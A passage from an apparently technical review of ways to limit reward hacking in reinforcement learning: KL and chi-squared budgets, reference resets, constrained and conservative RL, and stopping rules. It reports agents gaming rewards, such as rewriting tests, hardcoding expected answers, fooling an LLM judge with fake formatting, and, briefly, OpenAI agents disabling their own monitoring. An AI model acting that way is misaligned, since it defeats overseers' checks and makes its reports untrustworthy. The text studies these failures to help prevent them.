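No computer can run the ideal imitator, and the theorem shows only that a bad policy fits within the budget. Cohen's team therefore tested whether a real model has a similar weakness. Their agent played a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, an open language model, generated the student's lines and also served as the agent's reference policy. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and it had a hard budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral in each 256-token episode.

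With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty lines. An empty line from the teacher tended to draw an empty line from the student, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, and half marks on many quick exchanges added up. Most of the agent's divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns, because once a transcript contains several empty lines, Mixtral itself predicts more of them. Agents with 10 nats did this less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

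A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent when a student apologizes for bothering them. The agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than its budget suggests. The test used one crude reward and a handful of runs, so it is weak evidence about the theorem, but it clearly shows how an agent can use some of its KL budget to start a new pattern and then continue it with almost no further KL. The agent was also no less silent in longer episodes. For this reason, the researchers advise developers to watch total KL rather than KL per token.

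Their alternative is an imitator that assumes the worst. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models describe how a trusted programmer would behave:

| Model | Edit program | Read documentation | Rewrite a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
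| Lowest value | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0 |

The lowest values add up to 0.88, and with the remaining probability of 0.12 the imitator asks a person for help. If the set contains the true model, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would. A KL budget measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as one measured from the person, and an action the person would never take stays impossible.

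This repairs the theory, but nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. An ensemble of ordinary models is a natural approximation, but the researchers hesitate to recommend one where a mistake could be catastrophic, since all its models might miss the same possibility. According to an earlier theorem by Cohen and two co-authors, the requests for help should become rare over time. For a stalled optimizer, they would first become more common, because trying unfamiliar behaviour leads to situations where the models disagree.

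### Chi-squared limits

A different measure of divergence can bring an average limit closer to a worst-case one. Chi-squared divergence is the average, over the new policy's choices, of

π(a)/π_ref(a) − 1.

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability and the reference policy's, so a 22,000-fold increase enters the average as 10. Chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so the same increase enters as about 22,000. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 76% uses 10 nats of a KL budget but nearly 580,000 units of a chi-squared budget. A chi-squared budget of 100 would limit that event's probability to about 1%.

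Laidlaw and colleagues use chi-squared to prove a floor under the true reward. If the proxy has correlation r with the true reward under the base policy, and both gains are in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 when the chi-squared divergence is 1, but does not guarantee any true gain when the divergence is 4. An operator who can estimate r can check this guarantee during a run. No comparable result for ordinary KL penalties allows such a check.

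The theorem uses the divergence between occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation, and not just the divergence between the actions it chooses there. In the researchers' insulin simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far out of the healthy range. The table shows the true reward for the best setting of each method, with traffic and glucose rewards in thousands.

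| Limit | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

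Every limit prevented the collapse in true reward. Measuring situations as well as actions made the largest difference on glucose, while switching from KL to chi-squared usually helped a little. On the chatbot, where each conversation is a single reply and the two kinds of measurement are therefore the same, the advantage of chi-squared was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The researchers also picked each method's best setting by its true reward, which an operator normally cannot see.

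Occupancy is harder to measure than action probabilities. Laidlaw's team trained a second network to distinguish the situations one policy reaches from those the other reaches, and used its output to estimate how far the two policies' occupancies diverge. The extra work looks worthwhile for agents that take many steps.

### Dropping the penalty at a plateau

A run with a KL penalty can stall because the penalty is working as intended. The policy moves away from the reference until moving further would raise the penalty as much as the reward. More randomness will not help such a run. An operator can recognize this kind of stall by logging the reward and the penalty separately and checking whether a small further rise in reward would raise the penalty by about the same amount.

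Some developers, including Mistral, have removed the penalty altogether. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Ackermann's team compared the options on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using either a fixed rule or a small language model to judge the answers. The table shows true accuracy after training.

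| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a rule scored the answers, the penalty for diverging from the reference policy brought no benefit and lowered the smaller model's result by 8 points. Removing the penalty ruined the larger model when a judge did the scoring. The judge was given the correct answer, but the researchers saw extra brackets and invented formatting tags fool it in the smaller model's runs. Whether to drop the penalty therefore depends on how easily the score can be fooled. The researchers did not tune the penalty for these tests, so a better setting might have done less harm.

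Their own method, gradient regularization, penalizes large gradients. This steers training towards policies whose score hardly changes when the model's parameters change a little, on the theory that exploits tend to sit on narrow peaks. It did best in all four columns. It can make a run less likely to go wrong, but it can't replace a budget, because it places no limit on distance from the reference and, as the researchers acknowledge, could favour a broad region where the score is consistently wrong.

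### Resetting the reference

A less drastic response is to keep the penalty but update the reference. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the best-known version, NVIDIA's ProRL. With a fixed reference, the KL penalty eventually grows to dominate the objective, and progress stops. ProRL then replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, resets the optimizer's state and continues training.

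NVIDIA's companion report, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight successive runs and resetting the reference policy when validation scores fell or levelled off. Over the whole process, the model gained 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on code, 25.1 on science questions, 18.1 on following instructions and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

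These gains can't be credited to resets alone, because between runs the researchers also added data, penalized answers that failed to end, changed the number of samples and lengthened the context. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format, which the original model didn't follow. The most direct evidence for resets is that simply extending the first run led to a sharp drop on programming problems, while a reset allowed progress to resume. The reset also cleared the optimizer's state, which may explain part of that recovery.

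Ackermann and colleagues better isolated the effect of resets. They trained models to summarize online posts, resetting the reference policy every 200 steps, and evaluated the results with a gold reward model.

| Model | Fixed reference, win rate | With resets, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

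On a second task, general chat, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference at one model size and worse at two. The summarization experiments also suggest that the first sign of a plateau is too early to reset. The reward model became more accurate about the policy's outputs only after the reward had stopped rising, so some further training before each reset helped.

Resets remove the limit that the penalty was supposed to provide. Each round multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(reward/β), so after k rounds

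π_k(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(k · reward(a)/β).

If each round runs to completion, k rounds at β end at the same policy as a single run at β/k. For the coding agent, one round at β = 1 raises test rewriting from 10% to 17%, four rounds raise it to 50% and ten raise it to 95%. The policy moves at most 0.04 nats from its current reference in each round, so a chart of the penalty would stay low throughout, but after ten rounds the policy is 2.03 nats from where it began.

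A hard cap fails in the same way. Suppose each round may diverge from the previous round's policy by 1 nat, and an event that starts at one in a million scores best. The first round can raise its probability to 9.5%, the second to 68% and the third to 100%. The total divergence is then 13.8 nats, not 3, because KL divergences do not add up like distances. Caps on the probability ratio limit the total change more tightly, because ratios multiply. Three rounds with a cap of e can raise the event's probability to at most about 20 in a million.

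In theory, resets are equivalent to a weaker penalty, but only in the final policy they produce. In Ackermann's experiments, resets reached about the same proxy reward as a single run with a weaker penalty, but a clearly higher gold reward. Lowering β in steps while keeping the original reference recovered only part of this advantage. Resets can therefore be a good way to use a larger divergence budget, but someone should still decide how large that budget should be.

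An operator can track total divergence by using two references, a moving one that stabilizes training and the original, which stays frozen. At every reset, the operator measures the policy's KL from the original directly, along with the largest probability ratios in a sample of outputs. Adding up the KL from each round can understate the total. In the coding example, the sum is less than 0.4 nats, while the true total is 2.03. The operator allows another reset only while the total stays under a limit set before the run began. Each new reference also needs the same checks as the first.

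## Limits on harm: constrained and conservative reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning limits harm directly, whereas a KL budget limits how far a policy moves from trusted behaviour, whether or not the move does any harm. The designers define a cost that measures harm separately from the reward, and training maximizes the reward while keeping the cost below a limit. The policy can change a great deal as long as the cost stays below that limit. Applying this to a stalled optimizer is difficult because nobody knows the cost of behaviour it has not tried.

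### A separate budget for cost

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward and a cost for each action in each state, and a budget d. The aim is to

maximize expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d.

Most methods fold the limit into a single objective using a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price per unit of cost:

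expected reward − λ · (expected cost − d).

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (cost − d)).

The price rises by an amount proportional to the step size η when the cost is over budget, and falls when it is under.

The coding agent earned a reward of 1 for rewriting a test, 0.5 for editing the program and 0 for reading the documentation. Suppose that rewriting a test also has a cost of 1, and the designers allow it in at most 5% of choices. The table assumes η = 1, a KL penalty of β = 0.25 as before, and a policy that adapts fully each time the Lagrange multiplier changes.

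| Price updates | λ | Choices that rewrite a test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.66 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 5.5% |
| Eventually | 0.74 | 5% |

The final value of λ helps to diagnose a stall. With λ at 0.74, raising the limit from 5% to 6% would improve the training objective by about 0.74 × 0.01, or 0.007. If the reward has levelled off and λ has settled well above zero, the limit is holding the reward down, and raising the limit would mean choosing to accept more harm.

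The multiplier λ does not always settle so smoothly. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would always rewrite tests when λ is below 0.5 and never when it is above, so λ would swing back and forth. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces similar oscillations to the update rule, which responds only to the accumulated total of past violations. It adds one term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing, so that λ can rise before the total builds up. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, but tests it only in simulation.

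### Limits during training and limits afterwards

In the example, the agent rewrites a test in an average of 12% of its choices over the first ten rounds, more than twice the limit. This matters a great deal if the agent is exploring on real systems, but not if it trains in a simulator and only the final policy is used in the real world. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that many algorithms for constrained problems ensure safety only once training has converged.

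Testing only the final policy can miss harm done during training. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) trained simulated cars to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights. They counted collisions and departures from the road during 512,000 training steps, excluding the first 5,120, and then tested each final policy 2,000 times.

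| Method | Unsafe events in training | Collisions in testing |
|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 4,969 | 183 |
| SACLag | 1,755 | 33 |
| CAL | 739 | 23 |
| ORAC | 3,589 | 18 |
| COX-Q (the researchers' own) | 1,123 | 12 |

ORAC does not limit the harm done while exploring. Its final policy had slightly fewer collisions than CAL's, but ORAC had almost five times as many unsafe events during training. The researchers trained each method only once, so the small differences in the last column may be due to chance.

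Even a limit that holds throughout training usually applies to the expected cost. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example with a cost limit of 0.5 and two paths, one with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the other with no reward and no cost. The best permitted policy takes each path half the time, so half of its runs have a cost of 1, twice the limit. Like a KL budget, an average cost limit protects poorly against a rare disaster, so the designers also need a limit on the disaster's probability or a rule against the action that causes it.

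### Expanding a region that evidence has certified

SafeOpt is an algorithm that tries to avoid harm from the very first trial. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, designed it for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad setting hurts someone. In the original version, every trial must score at least h. The algorithm starts with one or more settings that are known to be safe and a limit L on how fast the score can change between neighbouring settings. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, that gives upper and lower confidence bounds for the score at each setting. A new setting x′ counts as safe if some setting x already in the safe region satisfies

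lower bound at x − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

Suppose a machine has a single dial, a threshold of 1 and a score that changes by at most 2 per unit of the dial. If the lower bound at setting 5 is 3, the algorithm can try anything from 4 to 6. A trial at 6 gives a lower bound of 2, which extends the region to 6.5. At 6.5 the score is about 1.3, give or take 0.4, so the lower bound is 0.9 and the region doesn't grow. After repeated trials at 6.5 narrow the error to 0.1, the lower bound is 1.2 and the region extends to 6.6.

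SafeOpt keeps two lists of certified settings: those that might have the best score, and those that might extend the certified region if they scored well. It always tries the most uncertain setting on either list, so when it is stuck, it gathers more data inside the region, often at the boundary, instead of going outside. The region may stay the same size for several rounds until there is enough evidence to extend it. An operator can end the search when the uncertainty on both lists falls below a chosen value.

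SafeOpt widens its search only when evidence indicates that the new region is safe, however long the score has been flat. This is nearly the opposite of a plateau trigger, which widens the search when progress stalls, even though a lack of progress gives no evidence about whether the next region is safe.

The boundary trials also help SafeOpt escape some local optima. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always picked the most promising setting certified as safe, using 100 random functions with 100 starting points each. The simpler method sometimes got stuck because settings near the boundary scored poorly, so it never tested them or found the better region beyond. On average, SafeOpt got closer to the best reachable score. The extra trials can be wasteful, though. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that SafeOpt expands the certified region in every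 direction, including ones already known to be worse.

With high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting, and it eventually finds a setting close to the best it can reach safely. The best setting overall may be out of reach. Sukhija, Turchetta and Lindner (2023) illustrate this with two safe regions separated by an unsafe gap. A search that starts in the region without the optimum can never reach it unless the operator supplies a safe starting point in the other region.

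### Assuming the worst about unfamiliar actions

Conservative reinforcement learning treats reward estimates with caution. It developed mainly for offline training, where an algorithm learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try actions itself. The algorithm estimates each action's Q-value, the total reward that follows from taking it, and shifts the policy towards actions with high Q-values. Estimates for actions that rarely appear in the records contain large errors, and the policy tends to settle on the action whose value is most overestimated. In ordinary training, trying the action would reveal the mistake.

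Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, adds a penalty to the training of the Q-values. The penalty pushes down the values of actions that the current policy favours and pushes up the values of actions in the records. For a single choice with exactly known rewards, it lowers the value of action a by

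α · [π(a)/π_data(a) − 1],

where π_data is how often each action appears in the records and α sets the strength. The table uses α = 0.1 and a coding agent that has moved towards rewriting tests.

| Action | Share in records | Share under policy | Reward | Conservative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit program | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Read documentation | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Rewrite a test | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.30 |

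Editing the program now has the highest value, so the next update moves the policy back towards it. The reduction, averaged over the policy's choices, equals α times the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the records, so the method is closely related to the chi-squared limits that Laidlaw and colleagues studied. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is at most its true value, although some individual actions, like editing here, can still be overrated. On many benchmark tasks, the resulting policies earned two to five times as much reward as those from earlier offline methods.

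The method penalizes rewriting tests because such rewrites are rare in the records, not because they are harmful. If the people who made the records had rewritten tests 80% of the time, the penalty would disappear. This penalty protects against errors in estimating the proxy reward, but not against an accurately estimated proxy that rewards the wrong thing. It also suppresses unfamiliar actions that are good. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, finds that conservative Q-learning tends to underestimate values too much.

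### Optimism and pessimism

Exploration methods usually add a bonus for uncertainty to an action's estimated value. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) describes an algorithm that subtracts it instead. Suppose one action has averaged 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and a less familiar one has averaged 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.25. An optimistic learner adds the uncertainty, gets 0.65 and 0.75, and tries the less familiar action, while a pessimistic learner subtracts it, gets 0.55 and 0.25, and stays with the familiar one.

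A stalled optimizer that is pessimistic about everything will stay stalled, because it never collects the data that would reduce its uncertainty. Even offline, pessimism is not always the better choice. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) cites a result for simple one-step problems in which optimistic, pessimistic and neutral methods have equally good worst-case guarantees, and each outperforms the others on some problems.

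Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, applied pessimism to whole models of the world. Their agent keeps its most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, which sets its level of pessimism. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.08, and predict that a new action will earn 1, 0.9 and 0. A familiar action earns 0.6 in all of them. At 85% pessimism, the agent keeps two models and takes the new action, whose worst case is 0.9. At 95%, it keeps all three and takes the familiar one. Lowering the pessimism after a stall would let the agent try the new action, but only by ignoring the model that predicts disaster.

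Cohen and Hutter's solution is a mentor, a person or trusted policy that sometimes chooses for the agent. The agent defers when it estimates that the mentor might earn clearly more reward than the agent would in its own worst case. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its requests become vanishingly rare. For any event in a class fixed in advance, the designers can also set the pessimism high enough that the agent will probably never be the first to cause it, and they don't have to name the event. But nobody can compute the full agent in practice, and it learns about unfamiliar situations only as fast as the mentor explores them.

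### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

Several recent methods avoid the choice by treating reward and cost differently. Optimism is much safer for reward than for cost, because a wrong guess about reward wastes a trial, while one about cost may do damage.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that lets an agent explore but falls back on a cautious policy already known to be safe. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the action and the fallback then takes over. If the total reaches the budget, the fallback takes over immediately. With a budget of 10, an agent that has accumulated a cost of 6 may take an action with an estimated future cost of 3, but an agent at 7 must hand over if the estimate is 3.5. The agent can therefore visit places that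 the fallback alone would avoid, while leaving enough of the budget for the fallback to finish safely.

The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty wherever the algorithm's model of the environment is uncertain. This penalty shrinks as data accumulates, so the agent can go further before handing over to the fallback. In simulation, the agent plans optimistically, with a bonus for visiting uncertain situations. A simulated run ends where the fallback would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would collect from there. This gives the agent a reason to find routes that do not trigger the fallback.

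Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every episode's policy satisfies the cost limit with high probability and performance gets closer to that of the best safe policy over time. In five simulated tasks where the fallback came from a simulator with the wrong physics, SOOPER stayed within its limit throughout. They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car received about twice the fallback's reward by the end of training without breaking the limit.

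*PROSH* places a filter, called a shield, between the policy and the world to change unsafe choices. Each state carries a remaining risk budget. If the policy's proposed actions have an expected cost above that budget, the shield mixes in just enough of the safest known action to bring the expected cost down to the budget. For example, if the budget is 2, the proposed actions cost 5 on average and the safest action costs 1, the shield substitutes the safest action 75% of the time. In six simulated tasks, the method stayed within the limit on four, apart from some early steps on two of them. On the other two, its average cost stayed below the limit, but the variation between runs extended above it.

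The guarantee for the shield is weaker than these results suggest. It allows the cost to exceed the budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the largest error in the learned cost estimates and γ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight. At γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.1 allows the cost to exceed the budget by 20, while the budgets in the experiments were 5 and 10.

Li and colleagues' COX-Q limits the size of each exploratory step. If the estimated cost is 8, the limit is 10 and the cost rises by 4 per unit of exploration, the agent may move half a unit. If the estimated cost is already over the limit and exploring would raise it, the agent does not explore. In the robot running tasks, this kept the cost near or below the limit for most of training. In navigation tasks, where costly events were rare, the algorithm underestimated the cost early on and broke the limit. The researchers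 conclude that biased cost estimates are a bigger problem there than the exploration rule. This bias is a serious weakness, because the agent has little data for estimating the cost of a new kind of behaviour.

### Requiring every plausible model to agree

Vignola and colleagues make the pessimism more concrete with an algorithm that draws random models of the environment, discards the parts that are inconsistent with the data, and allows a policy only if its cost stays within a slightly tightened limit in every model. In the paper's pendulum and cart-pole simulations, a version that checked only the average prediction broke the limit, while the full method did not. In three runs on a real race car, the full method stayed within the limit and the average-only version incurred higher costs. These experiments are small, but they isolate the benefit of accounting for uncertainty.

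The algorithm also requires each policy to visit situations uncertain enough to be informative. This requirement has no effect if the highest-earning safe policy already meets it. If no safe policy meets it, the algorithm stops exploring and returns the best safe policy it has. For an operator, this is a more useful signal than a flat score, because it means that further safe exploration would reveal little. As with SafeOpt, the theory guarantees a nearly optimal policy only among those connected to the starting policies by a continuous path of safe ones.

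The proof requires enough random models that at least one is close to the truth. If a random model has a 1% chance of being close for each variable it predicts, being 95% sure that one is close takes about 300 models for one variable and 300 million for four. The race car's observations contained 45 numbers, so that experiment used a small ensemble of neural networks instead, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it. The researchers say that far fewer models are enough in practice.

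### How well the assumptions hold

All these methods need a cost that measures the harm. Wendl and colleagues write that separating cost from reward prevents reward hacking, but it does so only for harms that the cost measures. If the cost counts only rewritten tests, the coding agent can leave the tests alone and write a program that returns the expected answers, which earns full marks at no cost. The agent must also be unable to change the measurement. OpenAI's agents changed theirs when they disabled their own monitoring.

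The second assumption is that the confidence bounds are right. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of replaced the theoretical bounds with a rule of thumb, usually because the proper bounds were too wide to allow any exploration. They tested a common rule, two standard deviations either side of the estimate, on 100 functions that otherwise fitted the theory. The bounds failed in 27% of data sets on average, though the rate varied widely between functions. On one function, SafeOpt tried an unsafe input in 2,862 of 10,000 runs.

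Fiedler and colleagues propose a version whose safety depends on a limit to how fast the score can change, not on how complex the function is. This limit is easier to judge for a physical machine, but operators have to know it beforehand, because the trials needed to estimate it must already be safe. Li and colleagues, who use an ensemble of neural networks, warn that the networks may agree too closely about unfamiliar situations, which would make the uncertainty look smallest where it should be largest.

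The third assumption is that the agent starts with a safe policy. Vignola and colleagues point out that without prior knowledge no policy can qualify as safe. SOOPER's theorem requires the fallback to cause no more harm than the best policy that meets the limit, starting from any state, including states that only the exploring agent would reach. A coding agent's fallback could be to stop and hand back control. This works in a sandbox, but stopping in the middle of a migration could leave a database half converted.

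### Language models

The Lagrange multiplier is the part of this work that has been applied to language models. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, uses human comparisons to train one model to score a reply's helpfulness and another to score its harmfulness. Training then maximizes helpfulness with the usual KL penalty and uses a multiplier to keep the average harm score below a limit, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes.

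Limiting the average harm score is weak protection. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes harm scores that can be negative, so very safe replies can offset harmful ones. If harmless replies score −1 and seriously harmful ones score 9, a model that gives a seriously harmful reply 10% of the time averages exactly zero. The harm score is also a learned proxy, which an optimizer can exploit like any other.

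Later methods address some of this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that Safe RLHF lacks. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. It also mentions RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of the average. Some of the tests are very small. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks its algorithm on a 70-million-parameter language model, using reward and cost models about 100 times larger.

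None of these methods limits harm during exploration the way SafeOpt and SOOPER do. This hardly matters for chat models, because a harmful reply during training goes to a scoring program, not a person. It matters for agents that learn or search while acting on real systems, but there seems to be no published test of certified exploration on a language-model agent. SafeOpt needs a measure of distance under which similar actions have similar effects, but two shell commands can differ by one character and have very different consequences. SOOPER and Vignola's method need a model that predicts what the environment will do next, with well-calibrated error bars.

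SOOPER's accounting would be easier to transfer. The software that runs an agent could assign a harm score to deleting files, using credentials or contacting outside systems, add up the scores over a session, and switch to a fallback while enough of the allowed total remains to finish safely. Someone would still have to choose the scores, and any action left off the list would add nothing to the total.

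## Deciding when to escalate, when to stop and when to ask

The operator of a stalled run can apply these methods in a fixed order, starting with the steps that are cheapest and easiest to undo:

1. Find the cause of the stall.
2. Try remedies that leave the limits alone, such as a larger test, more samples from the same policy, fresh runs or a repaired scorer.
3. If the policy has to move further from trusted behaviour, take the extra distance from a total allowance set before the run began.
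4. After each such escalation, measure the true objective with an evaluation that the optimizer never trains on.
5. When the allowance runs out or the evaluation stops improving, stop and report the result, or ask a person for help.

The total allowance has to be set first, because an operator facing a flat score has a reason to allow more. A simple way to divide it is to let each step use half of what remains. An allowance of 4 nats then provides 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and the policy never goes beyond 4, however often it stalls. For an agent at work, the allowance can count attempts, computing time or harm scores. It should not include new permissions, because repeated failure does not give an agent the right to do something its users ruled out.

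### Stopping when movement brings too little gain

Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule that stops training before the true reward can fall. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. This makes each policy a point in a space and each reward a direction, with policies farther along that direction scoring higher. The angle θ between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree. At 0° they rank all policies identically, and at 90° they are unrelated.

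The operator chooses a θ that the real angle should not exceed, and stops at the first step where

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin(θ) · G.

G is the gain per unit of distance when the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction.

Early in training the policy can move straight along the proxy reward, but later some frequencies reach zero and it has to turn aside. Suppose the true reward is at most θ = 30° from the proxy, and the policy now moves at 50° to the proxy. The true reward is then at most 80° from the policy's path, so it must still be rising. The proxy gain is cos 50°, or 64%, of G, the gain from moving straight along the proxy. This is above the threshold of sin 30°, or 50%. If the policy turns to 65°, the gain drops to 42% of G. The true reward could then be 95° from the policy's path, and so could be falling, so training stops.

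A plateau trigger would increase exploration at this point. But the rule covers a policy that keeps changing for little gain, not one that has stopped changing because, for example, every attempt fails.

If θ is large enough, the rule guarantees that the true reward never falls. When the gain per unit of distance shrinks steadily during training, as it usually should, the rule also picks the policy with the best worst-case true reward of any the run passes through. Overestimating θ only makes training stop too soon, but underestimating it can allow as much damage as having no rule.

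In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment. Most of the experiments had no fall to prevent, so the rule usually gave up reward without any benefit. It is therefore best suited to runs where a fall would be very harmful. For a large model, unlike these small environments, an operator would have to estimate distances from samples and θ from expert judgements, and both estimates would be noisy. The researchers suggest using such results to decide when to collect more information about the true reward, in which case an operator would use the rule to decide when to ask rather than when to stop.

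### Stopping at a level chosen in advance

Another approach is to decide how high a proxy reward should go. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use the term "proxy point" for the level at which more proxy reward starts to lower true quality. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human's, and the other whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. As either reward rose, an average of other text-quality measures first rose and then fell.

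Their best method reverses the usual objective by minimizing the KL divergence from the starting model while holding each reward at its proxy point. Each reward has a Lagrange multiplier that can become negative, so training pushes the reward back down if it overshoots. A score that goes flat at the proxy point is therefore the intended result and needs no response.

The method beat ordinary training with a KL penalty and remained more stable when training ran three times as long. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results. The two rewards were correlated, and proxy points that accounted for this worked better than points found for each reward separately.

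Finding the proxy points took several runs. Another version searched for them within a single run by checking the quality measure occasionally and adjusting the thresholds. Both versions need access to the true objective, and the experiments used automatic metrics as a stand-in for it rather than human judgement.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have reused the idea. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses it as a comparison method, with a language model as the reward model, and takes the most conservative proxy point from several runs. That is sensible if the points vary, but it requires deliberately overoptimizing several models first.

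*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses thresholds without any training. Its method, SITAlign, follows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means accepting a result that is good enough. For each of several possible next tokens, SITAlign estimates how the finished reply would score on each objective. It then favours tokens that maximize one objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping the expected scores on the others above fixed thresholds.

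To show that a threshold can be enough, the researchers had GPT-4 judge replies with harmlessness scores from −36 to 0. It judged more than 90% of those scoring at least −12 to be harmless. SITAlign then beat the best earlier method for balancing several objectives by 22.3% on helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 rated its replies as better or equal.

Up to a tenth of the replies above the threshold were still harmful, and that figure comes from replies the model wrote without any pressure to pass. Replies selected to clear the threshold may include more that exploit errors in the score. Still, a good-enough level can prevent needless escalation, because the operator can stop a stalled run that has already reached the level its users need.

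### Measuring the true objective after each escalation

All of these rules depend on measuring the true objective. Moskovitz and colleagues describe the most direct method, periodic rating by people, as simple but expensive. If people compare 400 pairs of answers from the old and new policies, the standard error of the win rate is 2.5 percentage points, so the new policy has to win about 55% of the comparisons for the operator to be fairly confident that it is better.

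Repeated checks also create false successes. If each check has a 5% chance of showing an improvement that isn't real, three checks have a 14% chance of producing at least one, and 20 checks have a 64% chance. An operator who keeps using the same questions to choose policies is also optimizing for those questions. Drawing new questions for each check, and saving one set for the end, reduces both problems. A few planned escalations are easier to evaluate properly than a long series of automatic ones.

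### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

An operator needs to know what an agent will do when honest work can't succeed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tests this with two sets of programming tasks: 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench. Each task has two impossible versions. The one-off version changes the expected answer in one test, so that a correct program fails. The conflicting version adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

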